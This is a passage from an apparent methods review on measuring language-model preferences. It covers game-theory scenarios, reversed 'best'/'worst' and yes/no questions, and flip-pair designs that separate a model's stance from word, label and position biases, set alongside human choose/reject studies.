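However, the prompt gives the model much of the strategic reasoning. At the low penalty, it states that a claim of 100 will likely bring 100 dollars and a claim of 99 will likely bring 101. At the high penalty, the second figure rises to 119. A model that ignored the other traveller and compared only the likely payments would find a difference of 1 dollar at the low penalty and 19 dollars at the high one. The points test used values of 5, 10 and 20, so it can't show whether these models would distinguish 100 from 101 even without a second player.

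A result that misses the significance threshold may be very close to one that passes it. To show that the penalty mattered, the researchers would have to test the difference between the two conditions directly.

### How often the words agree

The published results cover 12 comparisons. The final version leaves out the first version's results for Gemma and Llama-2 in the traveller's dilemma.

| Scenario | Solar | Mistral | Llama-2 | Gemma |
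|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air conditioner | Strong: don't use | Strong: don't use | Strong: don't use | None |
| Life support | Partial: use | Partial: use | Partial: use | Partial: use |
| Penalty of 2 | None | None | – | – |
| Penalty of 20 | Partial: 99 | Partial: 99 | – | – |

Both words support the same ordering in three of the 12 comparisons, all about the air conditioner. Six others show a partial preference, where only one word supports an ordering, and the remaining three count as indifference. The six partial preferences are unlikely to all be accidental, since chance alone should produce about one in 12 comparisons, and all six favour the option with the better payoff for the chooser.

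Given those payoffs, the count looks even less consistent with value-based preference. In every scenario, one option (using the air conditioner, using the life support, or claiming 99) is at least as good for the chooser whatever the other person does. No model strongly preferred that option in any of the 12 comparisons. The only strong preferences were for leaving the air conditioner off, which gives the chooser worse payoffs.

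The dependence of payoffs on another player may partly explain why a preference for higher value fails one of the two word tests in the life-support and high-penalty games, without any appeal to human psychology. It can't be the whole explanation, because the air conditioner game also involves another player, and three models passed both word tests there, in favour of cooperation. The games also have longer prompts than the points test, and a model passes them by showing a significant difference across its dropout copies instead of a correlation of 0.3. Roberts and colleagues don't report a control that replaces the roommate with a coin toss while keeping the payoffs the same, which would show whether the second player matters.

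### Are these preferences human-like?

In *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap* (Yamagishi, Li and colleagues, 2016), residents of suburban Tokyo decided whether to give a sum of money to a partner, who would receive double. When both players decided at the same time and the sum was 300 yen, 84.6% gave it away. Cooperation fell sharply as the stakes rose to 1,500 yen, which matches the direction of the language-model result.

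But each of these people played at several stakes, which seems to have been essential to the effect. A second experiment found the same pattern between 100 and 400 yen, so people were apparently judging each sum against the others. Most earlier studies had given each person a single stake and found that its size had little effect. On the television show *Friend or Foe*, cooperation did not vary between stakes of $200 and $16,000. A language model processes the air-conditioner and life-support prompts separately, so it is more like a person who sees only one stake. Yamagishi and colleagues also expected their conclusion not to apply where human life was involved.

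The comparison has a similar weakness in the traveller's dilemma, because the language models answered a one-off question while the cited human evidence for a penalty effect comes from repeated play. Roberts and colleagues cite *Individual and group behaviour in the traveler's dilemma* (Morone, Morone and Germani, 2014), which found that the size of the penalty affects how claims converge over repeated play. An earlier working paper, *Individual and Group Behaviours in the Traveller's Dilemma* (Morone and Morone, 2012), gives the round-by-round results. Players could claim between 40 and 200 units, with 20 people at each penalty. In the first round, the median claims were 99.5 with a penalty of 2, 124.5 with a penalty of 25 and 118.5 with a penalty of 40, and the differences were not significant. Claims rose at the lowest penalty and fell towards the equilibrium at the highest only over ten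 rounds. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest first-round effect.

Another result from human players fits the simpler explanation based on likely payments. *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma* varied each player's bonus and penalty separately from the other player's. Changing a player's own bonus and penalty accounted for the whole effect of changing both players'.

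Later studies have recorded the moves that language models make in repeated games, without asking for "best" or "worst". In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people averaged 212 units over 100 rounds with a fixed partner, while a separate group with changing partners averaged 157. Qwen always cooperated and earned 300 in both settings, Gemma's total fell from 289 to 270, and Phi's rose from 177 to 248. At least in this game, these models did not respond to changing partners as people did.

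The effect of stakes also varies between models. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that as the payoffs grew, Mistral Large betrayed more often and GPT-4o less often. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) kept the same interrogation story and multiplied all the penalties by a constant, from 0.01 to 1,000. This isolates the size of the stakes much more cleanly than the change from air conditioning to life support does, and it should make no difference to a player who cares only about the penalties.

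All five models responded to the change in stakes. Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91%, and it cooperated more at ordinary stakes than at tiny ones. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate stayed between 37% and 45%, and Qwen3 became slightly less cooperative as the stakes rose. The biggest changes came at fractional penalties, so the models may have been responding partly to how the numbers were written. Cooperation showed no consistent pattern from ordinary to large stakes.

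The prompts also told each model that it was either cooperative or selfish. At every level of stakes, Qwen3 and Grok cooperated more when told they were selfish, so a model's cooperation rate may be a poor guide to which option it would call "best".

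## Asking which is better and then which is worse

In the points experiment, four of the five models with a value-based preference kept it when asked for the "worst" option instead of the "best". Other researchers have reversed the question for summaries, search results, exam answers and moral stories. Their studies measure how well a model handles the reversal. A model that can't handle it could give consistent answers to the two questions only by luck. Most of the items in these studies have no stated value, so the results can't show whether a model prefers higher payoffs.

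### A score for reversed questions

Liu and colleagues express negation invariance as a formula. Suppose a model compares items x and y from a set X and answers A or B. Call its answer to the original question F(x, y), and its answer to the reversed question, with the same items in the same order, G(x, y). The opposite of an answer is written ¬F. Then

s_neg = 1 / (|X|(|X| − 1)) × Σ 1[G(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ¬F(xᵢ, xⱼ)]

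where |X| is the number of items and the bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not. The sum covers every pair in both orders. Four summaries make 12 ordered pairs, so a model that changes its letter on 9 of them scores 75%.

A model that answers at random scores about 50%, and one that always gives the same letter scores 0. A score well below 50% therefore means that the model tends to repeat its first answer. A high score doesn't show that the model compared the items, because it could score 100% without reading them by answering A to every "better" question and B to every "worse" question. Llama-2-13B may have done something similar with summaries. It scored 84.0% on negation invariance, but it kept the same judgement only 59.3% of the time when the order of the summaries was swapped, and it agreed with human judges on 58.3% of pairs.

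Liu and colleagues tested ten models from 2023 and 2024 on three tasks: judging which of two summaries is more coherent, which of two documents is more relevant to a search, and how two events in a story are ordered. They ran each task twice, once asking for a direct answer and once asking for some written reasoning first.

| Task | Direct answer: range | Direct answer: mean | Written reasoning: range | Written reasoning: mean | Models that improved |
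|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 48.9–84.9% | 71% | 40.3–82.8% | 64% | 5 of 10 |
| Documents | 39.4–89.2% | 78% | 56.4–83.0% | 73% | 2 of 10 |
| Events | 49.7–91.1% | 72% | 56.1–88.4% | 76% | 7 of 10 |

DeepSeek's model had the highest direct-answer score on all three tasks. Llama-3-8B did no better than chance on summaries. Neither did a Mistral model, at 51.2%, although it was one of the two models that passed every part of the points experiment. Evidently, a model that associates "worst" with the fewest points may still fail to reverse a judgement about prose.

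Writing out their reasoning had no consistent effect on the models' scores. On summaries, it lowered Llama-2-13B's score from 84.0% to 40.3% but raised Llama-3-8B's from 48.9% to 61.2%. Phi-3-mini fell from 75.1% to 43.0% on summaries but rose from 39.4% to 80.5% on documents. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model that writes out its reasoning may apply slightly different standards in each comparison. That alone could explain a modest decline but not a score of about 40%, which means the model gave the same letter to both questions more often than not. These were small models with little or no training in extended reasoning, so the results are a poor guide to how reasoning affects models today.

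### Reversing a ranking or a list

A ranking leaves more room for inconsistency. Zhao and colleagues took 1,140 multiple-choice exam questions, 20 from each of 57 subjects, and had five models rank the four answers from most to least favoured. They then had the models rank the same answers from least to most favoured.

| Model | Same first place | Same first two | Same full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
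| GPT-4o | 85.4% | 61.3% | 44.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 73.4% | 47.8% | 34.1% |
| Qwen-1.5-110B | 70.7% | 45.7% | 31.5% |
| Qwen-1.5-72B | 70.1% | 42.0% | 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.4% | 37.4% | 28.3% |
| Random order | 25% | 8.3% | 4.2% |

The full rankings matched in only 28% to 45% of cases, which Zhao and colleagues describe as a severe inconsistency. But an exam question usually has no correct order for its three wrong answers. Someone who knew that the capital of Australia is Canberra could rank Sydney, Melbourne and Perth differently each time without being confused about the question. The first column, which compares only the top answers, is the fairer test, and even there GPT-4o chose a different top answer on about one question in seven. When the top answer stayed the same, the models put the other three in the same order 43% to 52% of the time, compared with 17% by chance, so the rest of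 the ranking wasn't arbitrary either.

Instead of a ranking, Ahn and Yin (2025), in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, asked for a list. They gave six models a question with four or five candidate answers and told them to output the correct ones, then, in a separate prompt, the incorrect ones. Any answer missing from the second list counts as one the model considers correct. The score compares this leftover set with the first list:

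mismatch = 1 − 2 × (answers in both sets) / (size of first set + size of second set)

The average mismatch, multiplied by 100, was 40 for GPT-4 and between 60 and 80 for the five open models. Rewording the prompts or running them again changed the results little.

Omissions also raise the mismatch score, so a mismatch of 40 does not mean that GPT-4 contradicted itself on 40% of questions. Suppose it names C as the correct answer out of five, and then lists A, B and D as incorrect, omitting E. That leaves C and E, so the mismatch is 1 − 2/3, or 33 out of 100. If it omits two wrong answers, the mismatch is 50. The reversed question is harder to answer completely because it usually has three or four right answers, while the original has one. Some of GPT-4's errors were real contradictions, though. In one case, it gave C as the correct answer and then listed C as incorrect.

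Models with higher mismatch scores also tended to make more errors on a separate test of understanding negation, with a correlation of 0.67 across the six models. GPT-4's mismatch on maths problems fell when a sentence was added explaining that the incorrect options are those other than the correct ones, and also when the reasoning behind each candidate answer was supplied. Both results suggest that some of the mismatch came from misunderstanding the reversed question rather than from misjudging the answers.

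Models are sometimes more accurate when asked which option is worse. In *GRP*, Song, Zheng and Luo (2025) asked three models to pick the worse of two answers instead of the better one, and counted a judgement as correct only if it was right with the answers in both orders. Accuracy rose from 62% to 66% for GPT-4o, from 57% to 59% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 60% to 66% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also rose with a second set of answers and with a simpler prompt. One possible reason is that a single clear mistake is enough to identify the worse answer, while the better one may have only a slight advantage. Another is that models trained to be agreeable find it easier to approve a weak answer than to criticise it. Song and colleagues did not try to distinguish between these explanations.

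A model with higher accuracy can still be quite inconsistent. GPT-4o's accuracy figures show only that it was right under both wordings on somewhere between 28% and 62% of the questions.

### Recoding the answers

To measure consistency, researchers have to compare what the answers mean, not their wording. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether a model that grades text gives the same verdict when the instructions change in wording but not in meaning. It reports that an earlier version scored some answers incorrectly. Most of the prompts about factual accuracy asked whether a text was accurate, but one asked whether it contained errors. A grader that considered the text accurate should answer "yes" to the first kind and "no" to the second, but the scoring counted those answers as a disagreement.

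This can badly distort a result, as the running example shows. Option A1 is worth 5 points and A3 is worth 20, and three imaginary models answer two yes/no questions about them.

| Imaginary model | "Is A3 better than A1?" | "Is A3 worse than A1?" | Same word? | After recoding | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows stated value | Yes | No | No | A3 better, A3 better | Yes |
| Agrees with everything | Yes | Yes | Yes | A3 better, A3 worse | No |
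| Prefers fewer points | No | Yes | No | A3 worse, A3 worse | Yes |

Recoding translates each answer into a statement about A3. "Yes" to the first question becomes "A3 is better", and "yes" to the second becomes "A3 is worse". "No" means the opposite. Without this step, the model that follows stated value looks inconsistent, and the model that agrees with everything looks perfectly consistent. Consistent answers after recoding don't show that a model's preference is sensible, since the third model is also consistent.

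Song and colleagues built the recoding into the answer labels. A model that judged answer A worse had to output "B>A", the same label it would use if it judged B better, so the labels from the two wordings were directly comparable.

In the earlier version of JudgeSense, every grader appeared to contradict itself at nearly the same rate on the reversed questions. Models differ in ability, so a real difficulty with negation should affect some more than others. But if nearly all of them answer both forms correctly, the scoring will record about the same number of false contradictions for each. Bellibatlu and colleagues concluded that the test was at fault. They withdrew the data behind the figure and removed reversed questions from the current version, which therefore provides no evidence about how well its 25 graders handle a reversal. They note that leaving out these questions can only make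 graders look more consistent, because the questions were among the hardest in the set.

### Reversed questions on current models

The most extensive recent evidence comes from moral judgements. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) collected 1.1 million replies from eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol. The models read up to 105 short stories in six languages and answered questions such as "Was what Finn did wrong?" and "Was what Finn did right?" The researchers recoded all the answers as for or against one proposition, such as "what Finn did was wrong".

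They then separated the judgement from the effect of the wording. Let q₁ be the share of answers that support the proposition when it appears in the question, and q₂ the share that support the proposition when its opposite appears instead.

judgement = (q₁ + q₂) / 2

wording bias = (q₁ − q₂) / 2

For example, if a model answers "yes" to "wrong?" 70% of the time and "no" to "right?" 90% of the time, its judgement is 0.8 and its wording bias is −0.1. A negative bias means the model answers "no" more often than its judgement warrants.

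When the models had to begin with "yes" or "no", the bias was negative in all 48 combinations of model and language, and averaged −0.11. On average, support for a proposition was 22 percentage points lower when the question named it than when the question named its opposite. At least 22% of paired answers to the two wordings must therefore conflict on average, even in models from 2026.

These conflicts may not all be mistakes. Many actions, such as going for a walk, are neither right nor wrong, so a model can sensibly answer "no" to both questions about them. Huang similarly notes that "approve" and "oppose" are not perfect logical complements. But unless two options are tied, as 5 points and 20 points are not, one must be better and the other worse.

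Reversing a question with "not" causes a further problem, because an English speaker who disagrees can answer "Do you not agree?" with either "yes" or "no". Huang and colleagues compared two ways of reading each reply: a fixed rule that always counted "yes" as support for the term named in the question, and another model's judgement of what the whole sentence meant. The two readings conflicted in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones. A more careful check supported the whole-sentence reading in at least 93% of the conflicts after negative questions. Judgements read from whole sentences also followed nearly the same pattern across the stories as free answers did, with a typical correlation of 0.94, so the models had mostly kept their judgements but were using "yes" differently.

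A researcher who inserted "not" and recorded only the first word would therefore find a lot of inconsistency that isn't there, even after recoding. A question that begins "is it not correct that" can also encourage the model to agree with whoever is asking. It is safer to replace the evaluation word with its opposite, as Roberts and colleagues did with "best" and "worst". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) does this in most of its questions, pairing "is it true that" with "is it false that" and reversing the answer key.

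Current models still have some trouble with negation itself. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) gave open and commercial models pairs of questions that were identical except that one was negated, and found that both kinds of model struggled. The models tended to fall back on a particular answer whenever the question was negative. For example, a hypothetical model that always names Paris when asked for a city that doesn't fit a description will usually be right, but will be wrong when Paris does fit. Such a model can appear to understand negation because its habitual answer happens to differ from the one it gave to the original question. With only two options, the same habit would pull the model towards one of them whatever the question.

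*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) has the closest parallel to the points test. It asked models which of two items, such as cities, was larger, and then which was smaller. Accuracy tended to be lower for "smaller", but the gap shrank as models got bigger and was negligible for Qwen3-32B. These models had to recall the facts, whereas the points test gives the values in the prompt. If a mid-sized model from 2025 can reverse a comparison of populations with almost no loss of accuracy, a current leading model should be able to reverse a comparison between 5 and 20. There appears to be no published test of this on the models of 2026.

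### When people choose and reject the same option

People can also fail to reverse a preference, and psychologists disagree about why. In 1993 Eldar Shafir published eight problems in which one group of participants chose an option and another group rejected one. The best known is about a custody dispute. One parent is average in every respect, with a reasonable rapport with the child. The other has an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but travels a lot for work and has minor health problems. Of the people asked who should get custody, 64% named the second parent, as did 55% of those asked who should be denied it.

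If choosing and rejecting were exact opposites, the two figures would add up to about 100%, but they add up to 119%. Each person answered only one version, so the inconsistency is between the two groups rather than within any one person's answers. Shafir's explanation, known as compatibility, is that people look for merits when choosing and for faults when rejecting. An option with many merits and many faults, which he called enriched, gives people reasons both to choose it and to reject it.

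*Accentuation and compatibility* (Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues, 2021) repeated all eight problems with 1,026 people. Two produced an effect similar to the original, two produced the opposite effect and four produced none. The custody figures now added up to 101.8%. The results fitted another theory, accentuation, better. Under this theory, people feel more need to justify a choice than a rejection, so they give more weight to the differences between the options when choosing. This makes the more attractive option even more popular. In one problem, 85.2% of choosers picked the enriched lottery, but only 66.6% of rejecters kept it. In another, 9.3% of choosers picked the enriched political candidate and 29.1% of rejecters kept that candidate. In both cases, rejecters were closer to an even split.

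Simple mistakes would produce a similar pattern. If a quarter of the rejecters had accidentally named the option they wanted to keep, about 68% would have kept the enriched lottery and 30% the enriched candidate, very close to the actual figures. These two results alone therefore can't distinguish accentuation from error, though the calculation doesn't prove that anyone misread the question.

Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, replied that the descriptions were out of date. People asked in 2022 thought well of average working hours and a reasonable rapport with one's child, so the parent who was meant to be neutral had become attractive. The original ratings no longer exist, so the change can't be measured directly. Instead, they wrote two new versions of the custody problem using current ratings. In the first, with 552 participants,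 71% awarded custody to the enriched parent and 57% denied it to the same parent, a total of 128%. In the second, with 564 participants, the total was 119%.

The first of these results is hard to attribute to mistakes, although Shafir and Cheek agree that response errors contribute to such discrepancies in general. Occasional errors can move the rejecters towards an even split but can't reverse the majority. For a 71% majority in favour of a parent to become a 57% majority against, about two thirds of the rejecters would have had to answer the wrong question. Accentuation doesn't predict a change of majority either, so compatibility is the better explanation here, at least for options designed to have strong merits and strong faults.

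A language model could fail a reversal for the same reason. Suppose one summary is well organised but contains a glaring contradiction, and another is dull but sound. A model that gave more weight to merits when asked for the better summary, and to faults when asked for the worse one, would name the first summary both times. It would score lower on negation invariance even though it had understood both questions. This explanation doesn't work when two options are identical except that one is worth 20 points and the other 5, because the 20-point option has no fault to weigh against its merit. If a model calls that option both better and worse, it has either mishandled the reversed question or responded to something other than the value, such as the label, the position or the size of the number.

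The order of events in a story doesn't involve merits and faults either. If merits and faults were the main obstacle, the ten models that Liu and colleagues tested should have handled reversal much better in questions about events than in questions about summaries. But they averaged 72% on events and 71% on summaries, which suggests that most of those failures were more ordinary errors.

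## Separating value from label, position and answer word

Conflicting answers to a question and its reversal may come from misreading the reversed question, or from a tendency to choose the word "no", the letter B or whichever option comes last. Huang used a crossed design to separate such tendencies in ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Huang tested some of the models at several reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations and 1.35 million trials.

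Each trial presented one of 20 moral dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted dying and the redistribution of money. In every dilemma, one option serves the greater good by causing harm or breaking a moral rule, and the other follows the rule. The options have no stated values, so the experiment measures a model's stance, meaning how strongly it favours the greater-good option. The main results leave out two dilemmas that some models refused to answer.

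### Getting two measurements from two answers

Suppose the two forms of a flip pair differ only in their labels, so that an option is called A in one form and B in the other. Let p₊ be the probability that the model chooses the option when it is called A, and p₋ the probability when it is called B. If the model has a stance v on the option and a pull f towards the label A, and the two simply add up, then

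p₊ = ½ + v/2 + f/2

p₋ = ½ + v/2 − f/2

Adding the two lines removes f, and subtracting one from the other removes v. This leaves

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 (the stance)

b = p₊ − p₋ (the pull of the irrelevant factor)

Both z and b range from −1 to 1. If the model chooses the option with probability 0.9 when it is called A and 0.3 when it is called B, then z = 0.9 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.2 and b = 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The model slightly favours the option, but the label's effect is three times as large. A researcher who used only one form would conclude that the model strongly favours the option if it was called A, or that it favours the alternative if the option was called B.

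The model's favoured option changes between the two forms whenever b is larger than z in absolute value. In the introductory example, z is 0.9 and b is 0.6, so the favoured option stays the same.

### Answer word and position

Huang's main flip pair changed one verb. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to "Do you approve" of a course of action, and separately to "Do you oppose" it. To support the course, it had to answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, so here b is the pull towards "yes". It equals the share of "yes" answers minus the share of "no" answers, averaged over the two questions.

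If the prompt ends with "Answer only with yes or no", then "yes" also comes first, and a pull towards the first word would look like a pull towards "yes". Huang therefore repeated every question with "no" before "yes". Write d₁ for the value of b when "yes" comes first and d₂ for its value when "no" comes first. A pull towards the word "yes" has the same effect on both. A pull towards whatever comes first raises d₁ and lowers d₂. Hence

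word pull = (d₁ + d₂)/2

position pull = (d₁ − d₂)/2

and the two add up to d₁, the result that an ordinary test would give.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off had the largest apparent bias, at −0.91, made up of a word pull of −0.70 and a position pull of −0.21. Together these imply a d₂ of about −0.48. The model favoured the word "no" and, to a lesser extent, whichever word came last. It answered "no" about 95% of the time when "yes" came first and about 74% of the time when "no" came first, whether the question was about approving or opposing. Many of its replies didn't follow the required format, so fewer than half of the planned sets of matched answers were complete, and the exact figures are less certain than their direction. With reasoning on, the apparent bias shrank to −0.22.

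Claude Haiku 4.5 had a similar total, −0.74, but position accounted for nearly half of it. Swapping the order of "yes" and "no" would therefore correct Haiku's total much more than Sonnet's.

### Verdict attachment

The word pull still combines a pull towards a particular word with a pull towards affirming. Changing "approve" to "oppose" or printing "no" first doesn't separate them, because "yes" affirms whatever the question proposes in every version. A pull towards affirming could therefore cancel an equal pull towards the word "no", and the reversal would give a result of zero.

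To separate the verdict from the word that expresses it, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with arbitrary labels. One prompt told the model to answer "A" for yes or "B" for no, and another reversed the meanings. Combining the two verbs ("approve" and "oppose"), the two meanings and the two orders gives eight forms. A affirms in half of them and comes first in half of them, so any preference for a letter or position cancels out. The model's stance also cancels out, because affirming supports the course in the "approve" questions and rejects it in the "oppose" questions. Huang calls the remaining difference, the share of affirmative verdicts minus the share of negative ones, verdict attachment.

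On the ordinary flip with no reasoning, GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, had an apparent bias of −0.08 and a word pull of −0.03, neither reliably different from zero. But its verdict attachment was +0.42 (95% interval 0.27 to 0.58), compared with only +0.04 for Sonnet 4.5. Luna gave the affirmative verdict about 71% of the time, while a model that treated approving and opposing as opposites would give it 50% of the time. The ordinary flip would therefore rank Sonnet 4.5 last and Luna among the best, and would miss Luna's largest bias.

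Luna's attachment also appeared with four other pairs of labels and at three levels of reasoning. All 15 estimates lay between 0.16 and 0.42. With A and B as labels, the attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.22 as reasoning increased. The ordinary flip did not show this improvement and stayed between −0.07 and −0.09.

It isn't clear why the ordinary flip gave a result so close to zero. If the pulls cancelled, Luna's pull towards the word "yes" must have been about −0.45. Huang's other label pairs offer little support for this. When Chinese words for "yes" and "no" served as arbitrary labels, Luna's pull towards the affirmative word was +0.02, and with "I do" and "I do not" it was +0.29. Having to translate a verdict into a label may itself change how the model answers.

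A follow-up experiment sets a more important limit on the result. Huang rewrote the whole question, instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose", so that "yes" supported the opposite course of action. For instance, "Should she stay?" might become "Should she leave?" Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13, which was no longer distinguishable from zero, and a word pull of −0.29 towards "no" appeared. The +0.42 therefore describes only Luna's answers to "approve" and "oppose" questions. Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias remained after the rewrite, at −0.96.

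After a strict correction for the number of comparisons, 20 of the 23 configurations still had at least one measurable pull, but the stance could still be recovered. Huang also had models state their decisions in their own words and used another model to classify them. These decisions typically correlated with z at 0.87 across the dilemmas. Averaging over irrelevant factors therefore seems to leave a stance that other methods can also detect.

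### A pull towards "no", or towards disagreeing?

People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever a question asserts, a tendency called acquiescence bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models for this bias and reported that in English they instead tended to answer "no", whether it meant agreement or disagreement. It reported no clear pattern in German or Polish.

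The texts were mostly contract clauses and other legal passages. In the neutral version, a model chose between two descriptions, such as "valid" and "void". Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, and whether it disagreed. Models gave 31% to 203% more answers equivalent to "void" to the plain yes/no question than to the neutral version. Braun again counted more "no" answers from four of the five models on the "disagree" question, even though "no" now meant that the clause was valid.

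That last comparison uses the wrong baseline, because Braun compares the number of "no" answers with the number of times the model had chosen "void". But a model that answers "no" when asked whether it disagrees that a clause is valid should have chosen "valid". All five models answered "no" less often than they had chosen "valid". The "agree" and "disagree" questions also form a flip pair, so Braun's published counts for the 3,394 English questions are enough to calculate a pull without the neutral version.

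| Model | Chose first description, such as "valid" | "Yes" to "agree" | "No" to "disagree" | Pull towards "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.9% | 67.1% | 41.0% | +0.26 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 79.7% | 41.7% | 21.6% | +0.20 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 87.9% | 75.3% | 47.3% | +0.28 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52.1% | 38.0% | 7.9% | +0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 62.7% | 41.8% | 43.5% | −0.02 |

All three percentages measure support for the same description, so a consistent model would have the same percentage in each column. By this measure, four of the models favoured "yes", while GPT-4o barely did. The instructions always put "yes" first, so part of this preference may come from position. Braun's data show that these models accepted a description less often when it was posed as a yes/no question. But the neutral version always listed that description first, which may have inflated the neutral percentage.

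Later studies give better evidence of a pull towards "no". In the October study of short stories by Huang and colleagues, the average bias was −0.22 on the scale used here, which doubles the study's own figures. *RBCorr* (2026) also found a moderate bias towards "no" in every model it tested on yes/no questions. But *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* reports that some models strongly favour "yes" and others strongly favour "no". Claude Sonnet 5 had a word pull of +0.11, towards "yes", in Huang's dilemmas but a pull towards "no" in the October study, so the question evidently matters as well as the model.

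Removing "yes" and "no" altogether helps, but some biases remain. In another part of the October study, models answered with a letter that stood for a full statement, such as "I oppose what Elsa did" or "I support what Elsa did". They slightly favoured the statement listed second, by 0.05 on the study's own scale, and the statement that repeated the question's evaluation word, by 0.08. A question about opposing therefore made "I oppose" more likely. Reversing the order of the statements would cancel only the effect of position. To cancel the effect of repetition, the researcher also has to ask about supporting.

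### How "always B" comes to look neutral

Averaging across both option orders removes a bias from the estimate of a model's stance, but it can also hide the bias. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave nine models 18 dilemmas with no right answer, such as a choice between consistency and mercy. The models had to reply with A or B, and each answered every dilemma 40 times, 20 times with the options in each order.

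On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 40 times. Each option was labeled B in half the trials, so the model chose each option 20 times, as a balanced model would on average. The flip-pair calculation distinguishes these two cases by b. A model that always answers B has p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1, which gives z = 0 and b = −1. A balanced model has p₊ = p₋ = 0.5, which gives z = 0 and b = 0.

Researchers often summarise answers like these by how far they depart from an even split. Won and colleagues' extremity index is the average of 2 × |P − 0.5| over all dilemmas, where P is the share of the 40 answers that favour a given option. P is the average of p₊ and p₋, so the index is the average size of z. A low score could mean that the model is balanced or that it always gives the same letter.

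To address this, they check whether the model's most common letter for each dilemma is the same in both arrangements. If it is, they count the dilemma as position-locked. They report the share of locked dilemmas alongside the extremity index. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was locked on all 18 dilemmas and had an index of 0.06, whereas GPT-5.5 was locked on none and had an index of 0.95. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two measures was −0.986.

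Won and colleagues caution that this correlation results partly from how the index is calculated. A locked dilemma adds almost nothing to the index, so a model locked on half of its dilemmas can hardly score above 0.5. The correlation is therefore little evidence about the models.

A balanced model will look locked on some dilemmas by chance. With 20 answers in each arrangement, it has a 41.2% chance of a majority for A, the same chance of a majority for B, and a 17.6% chance of a tie. The chance of the same majority in both arrangements is 2 × 0.412², or 34%, which is about six dilemmas out of 18. DeepSeek's 18 and Opus's 11 are clearly above this level, but Claude Sonnet 5's nine is not clearly above it.

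The researchers then retested these three models under other conditions. The figures are shares of locked dilemmas.

| Model | Original software | Direct connection, reasoning off | Reasoning allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.00 | – | 0.22 |

In the last column, all three models are below the level expected by chance from a balanced model, so there is no longer good evidence that any of them is locked. They also no longer appear neutral. The extremity index rose from 0.34 to 0.64 for Opus and from 0.06 to 0.63 for DeepSeek. Won and colleagues conclude only that the earlier figures could not be read as neutrality, not that the later ones are the models' true values.

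Reasoning can't explain all of Opus's improvement, because more than half of it came before reasoning was allowed, when the researchers bypassed Anthropic's command-line program and connected to the model directly. In a later run at the highest reasoning setting, Opus reasoned before only 18% of its answers. For DeepSeek, the software and the reasoning setting changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

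### From two options to three

Flip pairs have two forms, but the points question has three options. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) handles longer lists by rotating them. With payoffs of 5, 10 and 20, the three orders are 5-10-20, 20-5-10 and 10-20-5, so a model that always picks the 20 picks each position once. Any unevenness in a model's picks across the three positions must come from questions where its choice changed with the order.

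Ok and colleagues turn this into an exact formula:

overall unevenness = flip rate × positional skew

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's choice changes when the options are reordered. A model that always answers A has a flip rate of 100%, because A stands for a different option each time. For the questions where the choice changes, the skew is the standard deviation of each position's share of picks. The overall unevenness is the same quantity for all questions.

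Two hypothetical models show why both factors matter. The first keeps the same choice on 60% of questions and always picks first place on the other 40%, so its unevenness is 0.4 × 0.47 = 0.19. The second changes its choice on every question, picking first place 60% of the time and each of the other places 20% of the time, so its unevenness is 1 × 0.19 = 0.19. Both models pick first place 60% of the time overall, even though the first gives a stable answer to most questions and the second never does.

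In tests of 41 models on 12 sets of questions, the flip rate (how often reordering the options changed a model's answer) fell steeply as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. Flips were concentrated on questions where the model gave its two leading options similar probabilities, so the order of the options matters most when the model has little preference between them.

### Applying the designs to 5, 10 and 20 points

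Huang and Won and colleagues used moral and value dilemmas, so applying their designs to options with stated point values goes beyond the results they reported. With points, the researcher knows in advance which option should win, and z measures value-based preference as the share of answers that favour the higher-valued option minus the share that favour the lower-valued one.

The nineteen-model experiment already crossed labels with positions in its 36 prompts. The prompts did not call for a yes or no, so verdict attachment could not affect the results. But the two evaluation words can serve as a flip pair. In the earlier invented example, "best" became four times as likely, or rose by two doublings, in both Model A and Model B as the value went from 5 to 20 points. "Worst" fell to a third of its starting probability in Model A and tripled in Model B, a change of about 1.6 doublings in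 each case. For each model, half the difference between the two words' changes in doublings is the part that follows value, and half their sum is the part that moves both words together.

| Imaginary model | Change in "best" | Change in "worst" | Part that follows value | Part shared by both words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +2.0 | −1.6 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Model B | +2.0 | +1.6 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

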